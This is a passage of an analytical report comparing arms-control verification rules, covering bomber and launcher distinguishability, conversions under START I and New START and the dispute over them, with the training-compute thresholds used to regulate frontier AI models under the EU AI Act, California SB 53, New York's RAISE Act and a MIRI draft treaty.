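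GAO doubted that this was necessary. The B-52H already looked different from other B-52s because of its larger engines, and the Soviet Union had recognised this during the SALT II talks. The Air Force was also converting every B-52H, so nobody would need to tell one B-52H from another. GAO suggested that a cheaper special marking might be enough if the treaty required any marking. Its argument seems right for the force the Air Force was planning, but it would have been weaker if the Air Force had later wanted to exempt some of its B-52Hs.

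### Removing a capability and marking it

A functional feature helps determine whether an aircraft can do a job, while an identifying feature only lets observers see which group the aircraft belongs to. Both can be useful, but they differ in how much they cost to reverse and how easily a state could fake them. The first and last rows below are invented examples.

| Feature | Cost of reversing it | How a state might fake it |
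|---|---|---|
| Tanker with its bomb bay permanently closed and the weapon supports cut out | High, because workers must rebuild part of the aircraft | Build a panel that looks permanent but opens |
| Fairing with cooling inlets on a B-52G carrier | Moderate, because removing it also removes the inlets | Leave it off a carrier and cool the systems another way |
| Fairing on a B-52H carrier | Lower, because the aircraft does not need the cooling | Leave it off |
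| Painted symbol | Very low | Repaint the aircraft |

It also matters which aircraft carry the mark. The United States put the fairing on the B-52s that had cruise missiles, so an analyst who saw a B-52G without one would conclude that it was not a cruise missile carrier. The Air Force could have cheated simply by equipping an aircraft with the missiles and leaving off the fairing. If the mark had been on the exempt aircraft instead, the Air Force would have had to add a false one to each hidden carrier, which takes more work if the mark is a structure but hardly any if it is paint.

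An identifying mark works best when its owner has little to gain from faking it. The United States had little reason to fake a mark on the B-52H because it was counting all of them as carriers. A mark alone would have been a poor safeguard for the tankers, since a bomber disguised as a tanker would have escaped the limits altogether.

Functional differences are not always permanent either. SALT II's definition required features that indicated what an aircraft could do, but set no standard for how hard they had to be to reverse. A bomber with its cruise missile pylons removed cannot carry those missiles on its wings, but ground crews could refit the pylons if the wiring and attachment points were still there.

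### START I's "distinguishable"

START I defined "distinguishable" as different on the basis of "the totality of functional and external differences". Satellites might be enough to reveal these differences. If the observing side thought its remote observations might be inconclusive, it could rely on what was visible during an inspection.

The American commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists explains that variants always had to differ in function, because a functional difference is what makes one item truly different from another. If the functional difference was inside the aircraft, the owner also had to provide an external difference that inspectors could see. The owner did not have to make this external difference visible to satellites or put the aircraft where satellites could see it.

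START I thus required less of the difference between items to be visible to satellites than SALT II's stricter standard did, but it was more demanding than SALT II's weaker standard about how the items had to differ. Because START I, unlike SALT II, gave each side the right to inspect, the negotiators could accept functional differences that satellites could not see.

The owner chose the distinguishing features. The commentary describes an "implicit obligation" to choose meaningful ones, and a dissatisfied party could raise the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. The owner had more freedom than under START I's rule for large new bombers, which put the burden of proof on the owner. The definition of "distinguishable" included no rule for whose view would prevail if the two governments disagreed about whether a feature was meaningful.

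### Bombers of the same type

START I divided the bombers of each type into categories, including bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, bombers with other nuclear weapons, and training bombers without weapons. Bombers in these categories and bombers with only conventional weapons had to be distinguishable from one another and from former heavy bombers.

A bomber's category greatly affected the warhead count. The table shows how many warheads 30 American bombers would have added if they were among the first 150 covered by the ten-warhead rule.

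| Classification of the 30 aircraft | Warheads attributed | Places used under the limit of 1,600 missiles and bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 300 | 30 |
| Equipped for other nuclear weapons | 30 | 30 |
| Training bombers | 0 | 0 |

If any bomber of a type was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, every other bomber of that type also counted as equipped unless it was both unequipped and distinguishable from the equipped ones. Thirty training aircraft that looked just like the missile carriers would therefore have counted as 300 warheads toward the United States' limit.

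START I also required variants within a category to be distinguishable, as its definitions in the Federation of American Scientists text show. Beyond the first 150 carriers, a visible difference between B-52Hs equipped for 12 missiles and those equipped for 20 would have lowered the warhead count by eight for each 12-missile aircraft.

Besides relying on differences in appearance, the treaty restricted conversions. It prohibited converting training bombers to any other category or former heavy bombers back into heavy bombers. A bomber converted from carrying cruise missiles to carrying other nuclear weapons could not become a cruise missile carrier again. Each side could have no more than 75 training bombers, former heavy bombers and conventionally armed heavy bombers in total, which limited how many it could secretly convert back.

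The treaty also barred long-range nuclear cruise missiles from the air bases of other bombers and required them to be stored at least 100 kilometres from those bases. A state that disguised a carrier would also have had to bring the missiles to it, giving observers another chance to notice.

The United States did not have to exhibit its very old B-52C, D, E and F bombers. Instead, it agreed to keep them all at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base, a declared site for converting or eliminating bombers.

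### Mobile launchers and launch canisters

For mobile ICBMs, the main task was to tell which type of missile a vehicle or canister was for. Under the START I text from Equipo Nizkor, the launchers for each new type of mobile ICBM had to be distinguishable from those for existing types and other new types, both with and without their missiles installed. The same rule applied to launchers converted for another type of missile. An empty launcher at a repair plant and a loaded one at a base can look quite different, so a distinction that worked in only one condition would not have been enough.

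Launch canisters for different types of ICBM also had to be distinguishable, because a canister hides the missile inside it. A full-scale training model of a missile had to differ from a real one in function and appearance, in ways inspectors could see.

START I still required some vehicles to be distinguishable from a distance. A mobile training launcher had to be incapable of launching an ICBM and had to have differences that national technical means could observe. Railcars at a former base for rail-mobile missiles had to differ observably from missile railcars in length, width or height. Dimensions suit such a rule because analysts can measure them in photographs and a railcar's length is hard to change.

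### Exhibitions and displays

Visible differences are useful only if the other side knows what to look for. START I therefore required each side to exhibit its weapons to the other. At distinguishability exhibitions, inspectors saw the features that set apart different kinds of bomber within a type. Technical exhibitions let them compare actual missiles and mobile launchers with the declared data.

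An example aircraft shows what a feature looks like but not whether the rest of the fleet has it, so each side also had to exhibit every training bomber, conventionally armed bomber and former heavy bomber listed in its first declaration. If a state later tested a long-range nuclear cruise missile from a bomber type that had never launched one, it had to exhibit, at each base, 30 percent of the bombers of that type that were equipped for other nuclear weapons. Those bombers had not needed a distinguishing feature before the test because no bombers of their type carried such missiles.

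The treaty also made it easier for satellites to observe the features that analysts had learned to recognise from the exhibitions. Each side could ask the other up to seven times a year to display road-mobile launchers, missile trains or bombers in the open. For bombers, the owner had to bring all movable heavy bombers at the chosen base out of their hangars. For road-mobile launchers, it had to open the shelter roofs and move the vehicles at least halfway out. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after it, which gave satellites at least six hours to pass overhead.

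### Who pays when two items look alike

Under both SALT II and START I, a bomber that the other side could not distinguish from a more restricted type counted as that type. SALT II applied the same rule to the similar silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, and START I applied it to newer cruise missiles whose owner claimed they were not nuclear. The rule gave owners a reason to pay for a clear difference. The Air Force's plan to spend $35 million on B-52H fairings suggests that this incentive was strong, perhaps stronger than it needed to be.

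START I did not say which missile type a mobile launcher or canister should count towards if it looked the same as another type's. An owner whose launchers looked the same had broken the requirement to make them distinguishable. The negotiators could have counted an ambiguous launcher as the type with more warheads. Without such a rule, the other side would have had to pursue the matter in the joint commission.

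The default also protects only against ambiguity that observers notice. If a state hid cruise missile equipment inside an aircraft that had all the agreed features of a training bomber, analysts would see no ambiguity and would count the aircraft as zero. To catch this deception, inspectors would have to examine the functional difference itself.

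## Conventional and nuclear versions of the same delivery system

A B-52 can carry nuclear or conventional cruise missiles, and a submarine's launch tube can hold one nuclear ballistic missile or several conventional cruise missiles. The nuclear and conventional versions may differ only in a warhead or a few internal switches and cables that satellites can't see. A treaty on nuclear weapons therefore has to either count some conventional systems or exempt them and accept the risk that their owner will restore the nuclear equipment. Versions of an AI model that differ only in their safeguards pose a similar problem.

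The strategic treaties dealt with conventional versions of nuclear delivery systems in three main ways. New START counted every reentry vehicle on a deployed ballistic missile, whatever warhead it carried. START I exempted newer conventional cruise missiles if they were distinguishable from nuclear ones. Both treaties also exempted bombers altered so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and New START extended this approach to individual submarine launch tubes.

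### Cruise missiles and the end of 1988

START I's rule covered air-launched cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres. Under the text in Equipo Nizkor, if a missile type was first flight-tested from a heavy bomber on or before 31 December 1988, every missile of that type counted as nuclear, whatever its warhead. A missile of a later type was exempt only if it was non-nuclear and distinguishable from nuclear missiles.

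The missiles below are invented.

| Missile | Actual warhead | First test from a heavy bomber | Distinguishable from nuclear missiles? | How START I treated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nuclear | 1985 | No | Nuclear |
| B | Conventional | 1985 | Yes | Nuclear |
| C | Conventional | 1992 | Yes | Non-nuclear |
| D | Conventional | 1992 | No | Nuclear |

A missile's classification affected how many warheads its bomber counted as. A bomber with missile D would count as ten warheads if it was among the first 150 American cruise missile carriers. With missile C instead, the same bomber would count as one if it could also carry nuclear bombs.

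The text does not explain the choice of date, but a date has practical advantages. A missile's first test is a past event that its owner cannot change, and designers of later missiles knew they had to include a visible difference. The disadvantage was that missiles like B counted as nuclear even if everyone agreed that they were not.

The treaty's definitions would not have helped an observer classify the later types. The Federation of American Scientists text defines a non-nuclear cruise missile only as one "that is not nuclear-armed". In practice, classification depended on differences that satellites or inspectors could see.

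### Bombers converted to conventional weapons

START I also let a state remove a bomber from the nuclear count by converting it. The state had to modify all the weapons bays and remove or modify the external joints for attaching nuclear weapons. The bomber also had to be of a type that had first arrived at an air base more than ten years earlier, so a state could not introduce a new type, declare it conventional and keep it outside the limits from the start.

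The United States stopped equipping its B-1 bombers for nuclear missions but never converted them under START I's procedures, so each one still counted as one delivery vehicle and one warhead. The Congressional Research Service puts their number at 94. Converting them would not have exempted them all, because the treaty allowed each side only 75 conventional bombers, training bombers and former heavy bombers combined.

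New START gave the owner more freedom in how to convert a bomber. The owner could modify the weapons bays and the attachment points for external pylons, modify the launcher assemblies that hold the weapons, or develop its own procedure. If it converted only some bombers of a type, it had to make them distinguishable from the nuclear ones and, unless the parties agreed otherwise, keep them at different bases. If it converted every bomber of a type, none of them counted toward the treaty's limits.

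The United States took the second course with the B-1. It agreed to hold a one-time exhibition in the treaty's first year to show Russia that the bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. All the converted aircraft were to have a distinguishing feature, which the parties would record in the treaty database. American officials reportedly displayed a B-1 when inspections began in the spring of 2011.

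Converting a whole type makes monitoring easier. Once every B-1 was conventional, analysts did not have to work out whether a particular one was nuclear or conventional, and a single B-1 with nuclear equipment would have been evidence of a violation. The exemption was also valuable to the United States, since 94 bombers would have used almost 12 percent of New START's limit of 800 launchers and bombers.

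### Submarines with conventional cruise missiles

Under START I, the four converted Ohio-class submarines still counted toward the warhead limit, at eight warheads for each of their 96 former Trident tubes. To remove the tubes from the count, the Navy would have had to cut the missile section out of each submarine. It chose to keep and refit those sections instead.

Each converted submarine has 22 missile tubes and can carry up to 154 Tomahawk cruise missiles, or seven per tube, according to a Navy caption reproduced by 19FortyFive. The first of the four, USS Ohio, went out of service in October 2002 and was still in the shipyard in August 2003.

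New START exempted the four submarines, but the United States had to exhibit each one within three years of the treaty's entry into force to confirm that its tubes could not launch ballistic missiles. If Russian inspectors visiting a ballistic missile submarine base found one of the four in port, they could examine it again to check that the Navy had not reversed the conversion. Russia could do this up to six times over the life of the treaty, but no more than twice for any one submarine.

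The inspectors were looking for the ability to launch ballistic missiles, and the Tomahawks did not count. START I's central limits covered ICBMs, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, but not cruise missiles on ships and submarines, whether nuclear or conventional. New START's limits also excluded them. The 1988 rule would have been harder to apply at sea, because satellites cannot see a cruise missile inside a submarine, whereas crews can bring a bomber out of its hangar to be photographed.

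### The dispute over Trident tubes and B-52Hs

To meet New START's limits, the United States also disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 remaining ballistic missile submarines, 56 in total, and converted 41 B-52H bombers. Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *After New START*, date the bomber conversions to between September 2015 and March 2017.

| American system | Number exempted | What happened to the nuclear versions |
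|---|---|---|
| B-1 bombers | 94 | None remained |
| Tubes on the four cruise missile submarines | 96 | 14 other submarines kept nuclear missiles |
| Disabled Trident tubes | 56 | Each submarine kept 20 working tubes |
| Converted B-52H bombers | 41 | 46 other B-52Hs remained nuclear |
| Total | 287 | |

Without these exemptions, the United States would have had to declare about 1,087 launchers and bombers in February 2018, instead of exactly 800. Russia's complaints that year and in 2023 were about the converted Trident tubes and B-52Hs, which closely resembled nuclear ones still in service.

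New START allowed a submarine to have some disabled launch tubes while still carrying ballistic missiles in the others. The owner had to exhibit a disabled tube once beside an unaltered one so that the other side could see the differences. Under the treaty's Protocol, the owner could disable a tube by making it too short or too narrow for a missile, or by removing critical parts. As outside analysts understood it, the U.S. Navy removed the gas generators that push a missile out of the tube and bolted the hatches shut.

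The bomber conversions involved smaller parts. According to a 2018 Russian letter quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, the Americans removed the switch that enables the nuclear weapons' codes, along with its connection box, and blocked the switch's place with a plate. They also removed cable connectors and capped bundles of wires. Reversing these steps would require the parts and some electrical work, but not rebuilding the airframe.

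Russia said in February 2018 that it was unable to confirm that the tubes and bombers could no longer use nuclear weapons. Counting them would have brought the American total to nearly 900, well above the limit. When Russia suspended its participation five years later, its Foreign Ministry declared that the United States was "in material breach" of the treaty (Bugos, 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*).

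The State Department replied that the United States had exhibited the converted tubes and bombers, and that Russia could examine them as the treaty allowed. American officials also argued that New START did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that inspections would reveal any attempt to reverse them while the treaty was in force.

The treaty's text better supports the American position. It required the owner to make a launcher or bomber incapable of using nuclear weapons, and the owner could meet that requirement even if a shipyard could later undo the work. If a procedure was in doubt, the owner had to demonstrate it, but the other party had no right to reject it.

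Russia's complaint still had some force, particularly about the submarines. A working tube counted towards the limit of 800 even without a missile, but removing its gas generator took it out of the count, although the Navy could replace the generator. The American answer also relied on inspections, which stopped in 2020, so Russia could no longer check that the conversions were still in place.

The two governments might have avoided the dispute by stating what would happen if the other side remained unconvinced. START I's rule for large new bombers did this by letting an unsatisfied party continue to count the aircraft as heavy. Under New START's conversion rules, the owner benefited if doubts remained unresolved. Negotiators had wanted simple and inexpensive procedures, partly because START I's procedures had been costly, and Russia itself had complained about the cost.

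The complaint does not seem to have determined Russia's policy towards the treaty. Russian officials said the United States should address the complaint before any extension, but in 2021 Russia agreed to extend New START without a resolution. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the analyst Heather Williams, quoted by Bugos, wrote that the treaty's fate was "really about Ukraine". Another analyst, Andrey Baklitskiy, called the suspension a political decision that resulted from bad relations.

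### Reversing the conversions after February 2026

Estimates made as the treaty neared its end suggest that Russia was right about how easily the United States could restore the bombers. *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) reports the official estimate, which Scappatura and Tanter say covers about 30 aircraft, or $150,000 each. An official in the B-52 programme office called the work "relatively easy". Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said it would cost "a great deal of money", but the Air Force's estimate is more specific.

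Of the 41 converted bombers, 30 were still in the active fleet at the start of 2026. Ten were in long-term storage, and one had been lost in an accident. A law signed in December 2024 authorised but did not require the Air Force to restore the bombers' nuclear capability once New START was no longer in force. If the Air Force used this authority, it had to begin within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by the end of 2029.

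In February 2026, after the treaty expired, Air Force Global Strike Command told TWZ that it could make the whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable "if directed by the President". It declined to discuss its current posture, and the government had announced no decision to convert the bombers. Analysts might notice a conversion from the outside, because the nuclear B-52Hs have a prominent antenna on each side of the rear fuselage.

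That same month, Taiwan's Liberty Times relayed a New York Times report that the United States intended to reopen the four closed tubes on each submarine. Fully loaded Tridents in all 56 tubes would carry 448 warheads. But the head of US Strategic Command told the Senate in March that each submarine had 20 tubes, according to Defense One (2026), and *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026) still gave that figure in October. There is therefore public evidence that the United States has prepared to reverse the conversions, but none that it had done so by October.

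Restoring the bombers would also add less firepower at first than their capacity suggests. Each B-52H can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so a nuclear fleet of 76 could carry 1,520, compared with 920 for a fleet of 46. Scappatura and Tanter cite an estimate of only about 500 missiles assigned to the B-52s, which 25 fully loaded bombers could carry. The Air Force could spread the missiles over more aircraft, but the extra 30 bombers would not increase the number it could launch at once until it had more missiles. New START counted bombers and did not limit these missiles, so a monitor who watched only the conversions would have missed that the supply of missiles was the tighter limit.

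### Ballistic missiles with conventional warheads

During the New START negotiations, the United States was considering conventional warheads for some of its long-range ballistic missiles, so that it could strike distant targets quickly without using nuclear weapons. Russia wanted to ban such warheads on strategic missiles and raised three objections:

- A country that detected a launch might not know whether the missile was nuclear or where it was going.
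- Accurate conventional warheads could destroy important Russian targets with little warning, and the United States might be more willing to use them than nuclear ones.
- The United States could later replace the conventional warheads with nuclear ones and exceed the treaty's limits.

The United States rejected a ban and said it did not envisage using the weapons against Russia. The two governments compromised by permitting conventional warheads but counting each one toward the limit of 1,550 warheads, and its missile toward the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

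Counting conventional warheads along with nuclear ones dealt well with the third objection. If the United States replaced a conventional warhead with a nuclear one, its total would stay the same. Inspectors therefore did not need to find out what was inside a reentry vehicle, and its owner did not need to reveal the design. The rule did not address the other two objections, because a radar operator would be just as uncertain about an incoming missile's warhead. It only discouraged each side from deploying conventionally armed missiles in large numbers.

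The main argument against this rule is that it counts conventional weapons toward the limits of a nuclear treaty. The effect was small for the force the United States had in mind. Twenty missiles with one conventional warhead each would have used 1.3 percent of the warhead limit and 2.9 percent of the missile and bomber limit. A force of 100 would have used a seventh of the missile and bomber limit, and a government with plans on that scale would probably have pressed for an exemption. The rule also doesn't lower a state's count when it replaces a nuclear warhead with a conventional one, a change many supporters of arms control would welcome.

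Counting conventionally armed ballistic missiles under the same limits as nuclear ones seems better than exempting them. An exemption would have required inspectors to tell nuclear from conventional warheads without learning secrets about either. New START had no procedure for that, since its neutron test did not apply to reentry vehicles.

The negotiators banned any further conversion of another kind of shared launcher. The United States had changed five ICBM silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to hold missile defence interceptors, and Russia worried that it could quickly put ICBMs back. Russia first asked the United States to reverse the work or count the silos. It later accepted that the five would not count, and both sides agreed not to convert any more ballistic missile launchers for interceptors, or the reverse. The ban removed the need to inspect interceptor silos. The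 United States gave up little by agreeing to it, since its officials said that building new silos for interceptors would be cheaper than converting old ones.

### Boost-glide weapons

A boost-glide weapon fits poorly into the older treaty categories. A rocket carries it to high speed, then a glide vehicle separates and flies on without an engine, using aerodynamic lift to travel farther and manoeuvre. START I defined a ballistic missile as one with a ballistic trajectory "over most of its flight path", which excludes a weapon that glides most of the way. The weapon is not clearly a cruise missile either, because START I defined a cruise missile as "self-propelled" as well as kept up by lift.

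If one party to New START thought that a "new kind" of strategic arm was emerging, one that did not fit the treaty's existing categories, it could raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body. Under Russia's ratification law, new kinds of strategic weapon, including the conventional long-range systems the United States was considering, should count toward the treaty's limits, and the parties should agree on how to count them before deployment. The United States held that it could deploy such a weapon before the discussions ended and did not have to accept Russia's view that it counted.

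The United States had defended a narrow reading of New START when the new weapons were likely to be its own, but that reading gave Russia the same freedom. By 2019 American officials were complaining that Russia was developing new kinds of strategic weapons that would not count under the treaty, and some American analysts wanted to refuse an extension unless Russia agreed to include them. The earlier American reading left the United States little legal basis for objecting to these weapons.

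In November 2019, however, Russia exhibited its Avangard glide vehicle to the United States under New START's procedures. That one exhibition could not settle how the treaty should treat glide vehicles in general, especially conventional ones on rockets that the treaty did not already cover.

The case for counting conventional glide weapons of intercontinental range is similar to that for conventional ballistic missiles. Like those missiles, glide weapons can threaten important targets, and if a nuclear warhead fits, a state could build a force outside the limits and add nuclear warheads later. The case against is that counting each weapon as a fixed amount against the limits would discourage weapons that might replace nuclear ones for some missions. An exemption based on visible differences could meet that objection, but the differences would have to show that the glide vehicle couldn't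 carry a nuclear warhead, and a distinctive shape would show only its type.

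## Training compute as a threshold for AI models

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which AI models fall under their rules for the most advanced systems. Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, much as diameter was a proxy for the range of an Iraqi missile. It is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten. 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and adding one to the exponent multiplies the total by ten.

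### Three laws and a proposal

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The European Commission's *Article 51* still gives that figure in the text as of July 2026. The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all is much lower, generally 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

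A developer may contest the presumption of systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). START I's 310-square-metre rule for new bombers also set a presumption that the owner could rebut. The Commission may also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

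California's law is simpler. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "frontier model" is a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The law contains no presumption for developers to contest and no procedure for designating a model below the threshold as a frontier model. It covers a developer as soon as the developer starts a training run in which it intends to use that much compute. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

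The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses almost the same words. The governor signed the original law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institute's draft treaty, which would ban large training runs. No government has adopted the treaty, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

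| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Safety disclosures and incident reports | Enacted September 2025 |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety disclosures and incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | Ban on training | Proposal |
| MIRI draft | 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of an existing model | Proposal |
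| MIRI draft | 10^22 FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring | Proposal |

The thresholds differ widely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. This is below the main threshold in all three laws, but the MIRI draft would have prohibited the training run. The draft deliberately sets low thresholds because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and MIRI considers a threshold that is too high far worse than one that is too low.

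### Calculating training compute

For a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, engineers have a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mainly the model's weights. Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

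A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model's training compute is well above the EU threshold but only 36 percent of the threshold in the two American laws.

The estimate covers one pass of training over a body of text. It leaves out:

- later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones
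- failed runs and smaller experiments
- the compute that other models used to write or filter the training text
- the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which becomes substantial in long texts

The formula can also give too high a figure. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. An analyst who knew only the total number of parameters would overestimate the compute tenfold.

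Lawmakers have closed some of these gaps. California and New York count the compute used for fine-tuning (further training for particular uses), reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Their definitions leave unclear whether failed runs or the compute used to produce training text also count. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include a separate annex on the calculation.

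Chips can work faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, but each operation is less precise. If a rule converted all operations into 16-bit equivalents, a developer could lower its count by switching to 8-bit numbers. The MIRI draft therefore counts the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. START I's negotiators fixed the fuel reserve in their definition of a bomber's range for a similar reason.

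### Who can check the figure

The developer can take the number of parameters and tokens from its own records. An outsider who obtained the finished model could count the parameters, but the weights would not reveal how many tokens went into training. An inspector without the records would have to work from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

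Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If 20,000 of them trained a model for 53 days at 40 percent of that peak speed, the total would be about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An observer who knew the number of chips and the dates, but knew only that the chips ran at between 30 and 50 percent of peak speed, would calculate a total between 2.7 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That whole range is above the EU threshold and below California's, but an estimate this rough would not be good enough to classify a model close to either threshold.

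The observer would also have to know what the chips were doing. A data centre might be running models for users, training several models or sitting partly idle, and these look much alike from outside.

Scher and colleagues would use inspectors to enforce limits on training compute. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. With 16 H100s at realistic but optimistic settings, a developer would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. A developer could therefore pass the monitoring threshold in secret, but would find it impractical to reach the banned level on one small cluster. For a declared run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code, give access to its data and estimate the compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors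 at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

SB 53 has nothing comparable and leaves the calculation to the developer. But the law requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition by January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law applies to it, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but rather badly on the third if outsiders have no access to records or chips.

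| Line | What it measures | Who can check it | How long it stays meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR's 300 km and 500 kg | The most the hardware can do | Officials with design data; others by estimate | Decades, while crude warheads stay heavy |
| START I's throw-weight limit for light missiles | Payload shown in tests | The other side, from tracking and telemetry | As long as missiles remain the main concern |
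| Iraq's 600 mm diameter limit | Room for propellant | Inspectors at the workshop | While engines and missile lengths stay similar |
| Training compute | Arithmetic used in training | The developer; others through records or chips | Perhaps a few years |

A compute threshold is more like the diameter limit than a range limit, because it restricts what goes into the product. But the physics that connects propellant to range does not change, while developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

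### What can replace training compute

A developer can reach a given level of performance with less training compute by using more of something else, much as a missile can fly farther with a lighter payload. But nobody has an equation for this tradeoff that works across tasks.

One substitute is inference compute, the arithmetic that a model performs each time someone uses it. A model often does better on a hard problem if it writes out a long chain of reasoning, or tries several answers and chooses among them. Each token it writes takes about two operations per parameter. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, which needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train:

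| Length of answer | Inference compute per answer | Training compute counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10^14 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100,000 tokens | 2 × 10^16 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |

The second answer uses a hundred times as much compute and may be much better, but the model stays below the EU threshold. The size of the improvement depends on the task, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cautions that the amount of inference compute needed to substitute for a given amount of training compute could also vary by task.

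This substitution has a limit that the missile trade-off lacks. A developer can train a model once and then copy it freely, but every use requires inference compute. About 300 million of the longer answers would take as much compute as the training run. A user with few chips might solve a handful of hard problems this way, but could not run thousands of such models at once.

Another substitute is distillation, in which a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model helps train one with 3 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training the smaller model takes 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of what the large one needed. That would put the smaller model below even the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. The EU guidelines prevent this by counting the original model's compute toward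 the smaller model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

New York, by contrast, dropped distillation from the amended definition in its RAISE Act. JD Supra reports that the original act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. A lawyer could argue that a distilled model is a "material modification" of the larger one, but that phrase does not fit a separately trained model well.

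Developers can also improve a model by choosing better training text or doing more of the training after the first stage. Compute and performance can be only loosely connected. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August, but the research group Epoch AI found that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute.

### How better algorithms erode the line

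Improvements in training methods reduce the compute that a given capability needs. If it falls by the same factor every year:

compute needed = original compute ÷ (annual factor)^(number of years)

For a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP, the results are:

| Annual reduction | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
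| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Fivefold | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^23 | 8.0 × 10^22 |

At the threefold rate, a developer could match the original model after three years with less than 4 percent of the compute. If the threshold stayed at 10^25 FLOP, a model trained with just under that amount could by then do what would once have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above even California's threshold.

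The three rates are assumptions, and after three years the twofold and fivefold results differ by a factor of about 16. Researchers infer the rate by comparing older and newer models that perform about equally well, and their estimate depends on the test and on whether they count better data as an algorithmic gain. Writing a fixed annual reduction into a treaty would therefore be risky.

Capable models were already appearing below the EU threshold in 2025. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold, and describe the model as near the state of the art in August 2025. They put DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. These examples do not show how much of the gain came from algorithms, because better data, reinforcement learning and distillation could all have contributed, but the cause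 makes little difference for the threshold.

Under the MIRI draft, a technical body could change the compute thresholds as they erode. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. To slow the erosion, the draft would also restrict research into better algorithms and allow only approved training techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP.

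### Raising or lowering the threshold

Better algorithms let capable models stay below a fixed compute threshold, while growing budgets push more models above it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 threshold in the coming months, and described the figure as a relic of 2023. The same threshold can therefore include large models that are no longer exceptional while missing smaller ones that are.

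How a regulator should respond depends on the purpose of the rule. If the rule is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, whatever they can do, the threshold should rise as developers use more compute. If it is meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, and the rule will cover more developers each year. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a regulator with a capability-based rule would have to lower a threshold of 10^25 operations to about 10^24 within roughly two years.

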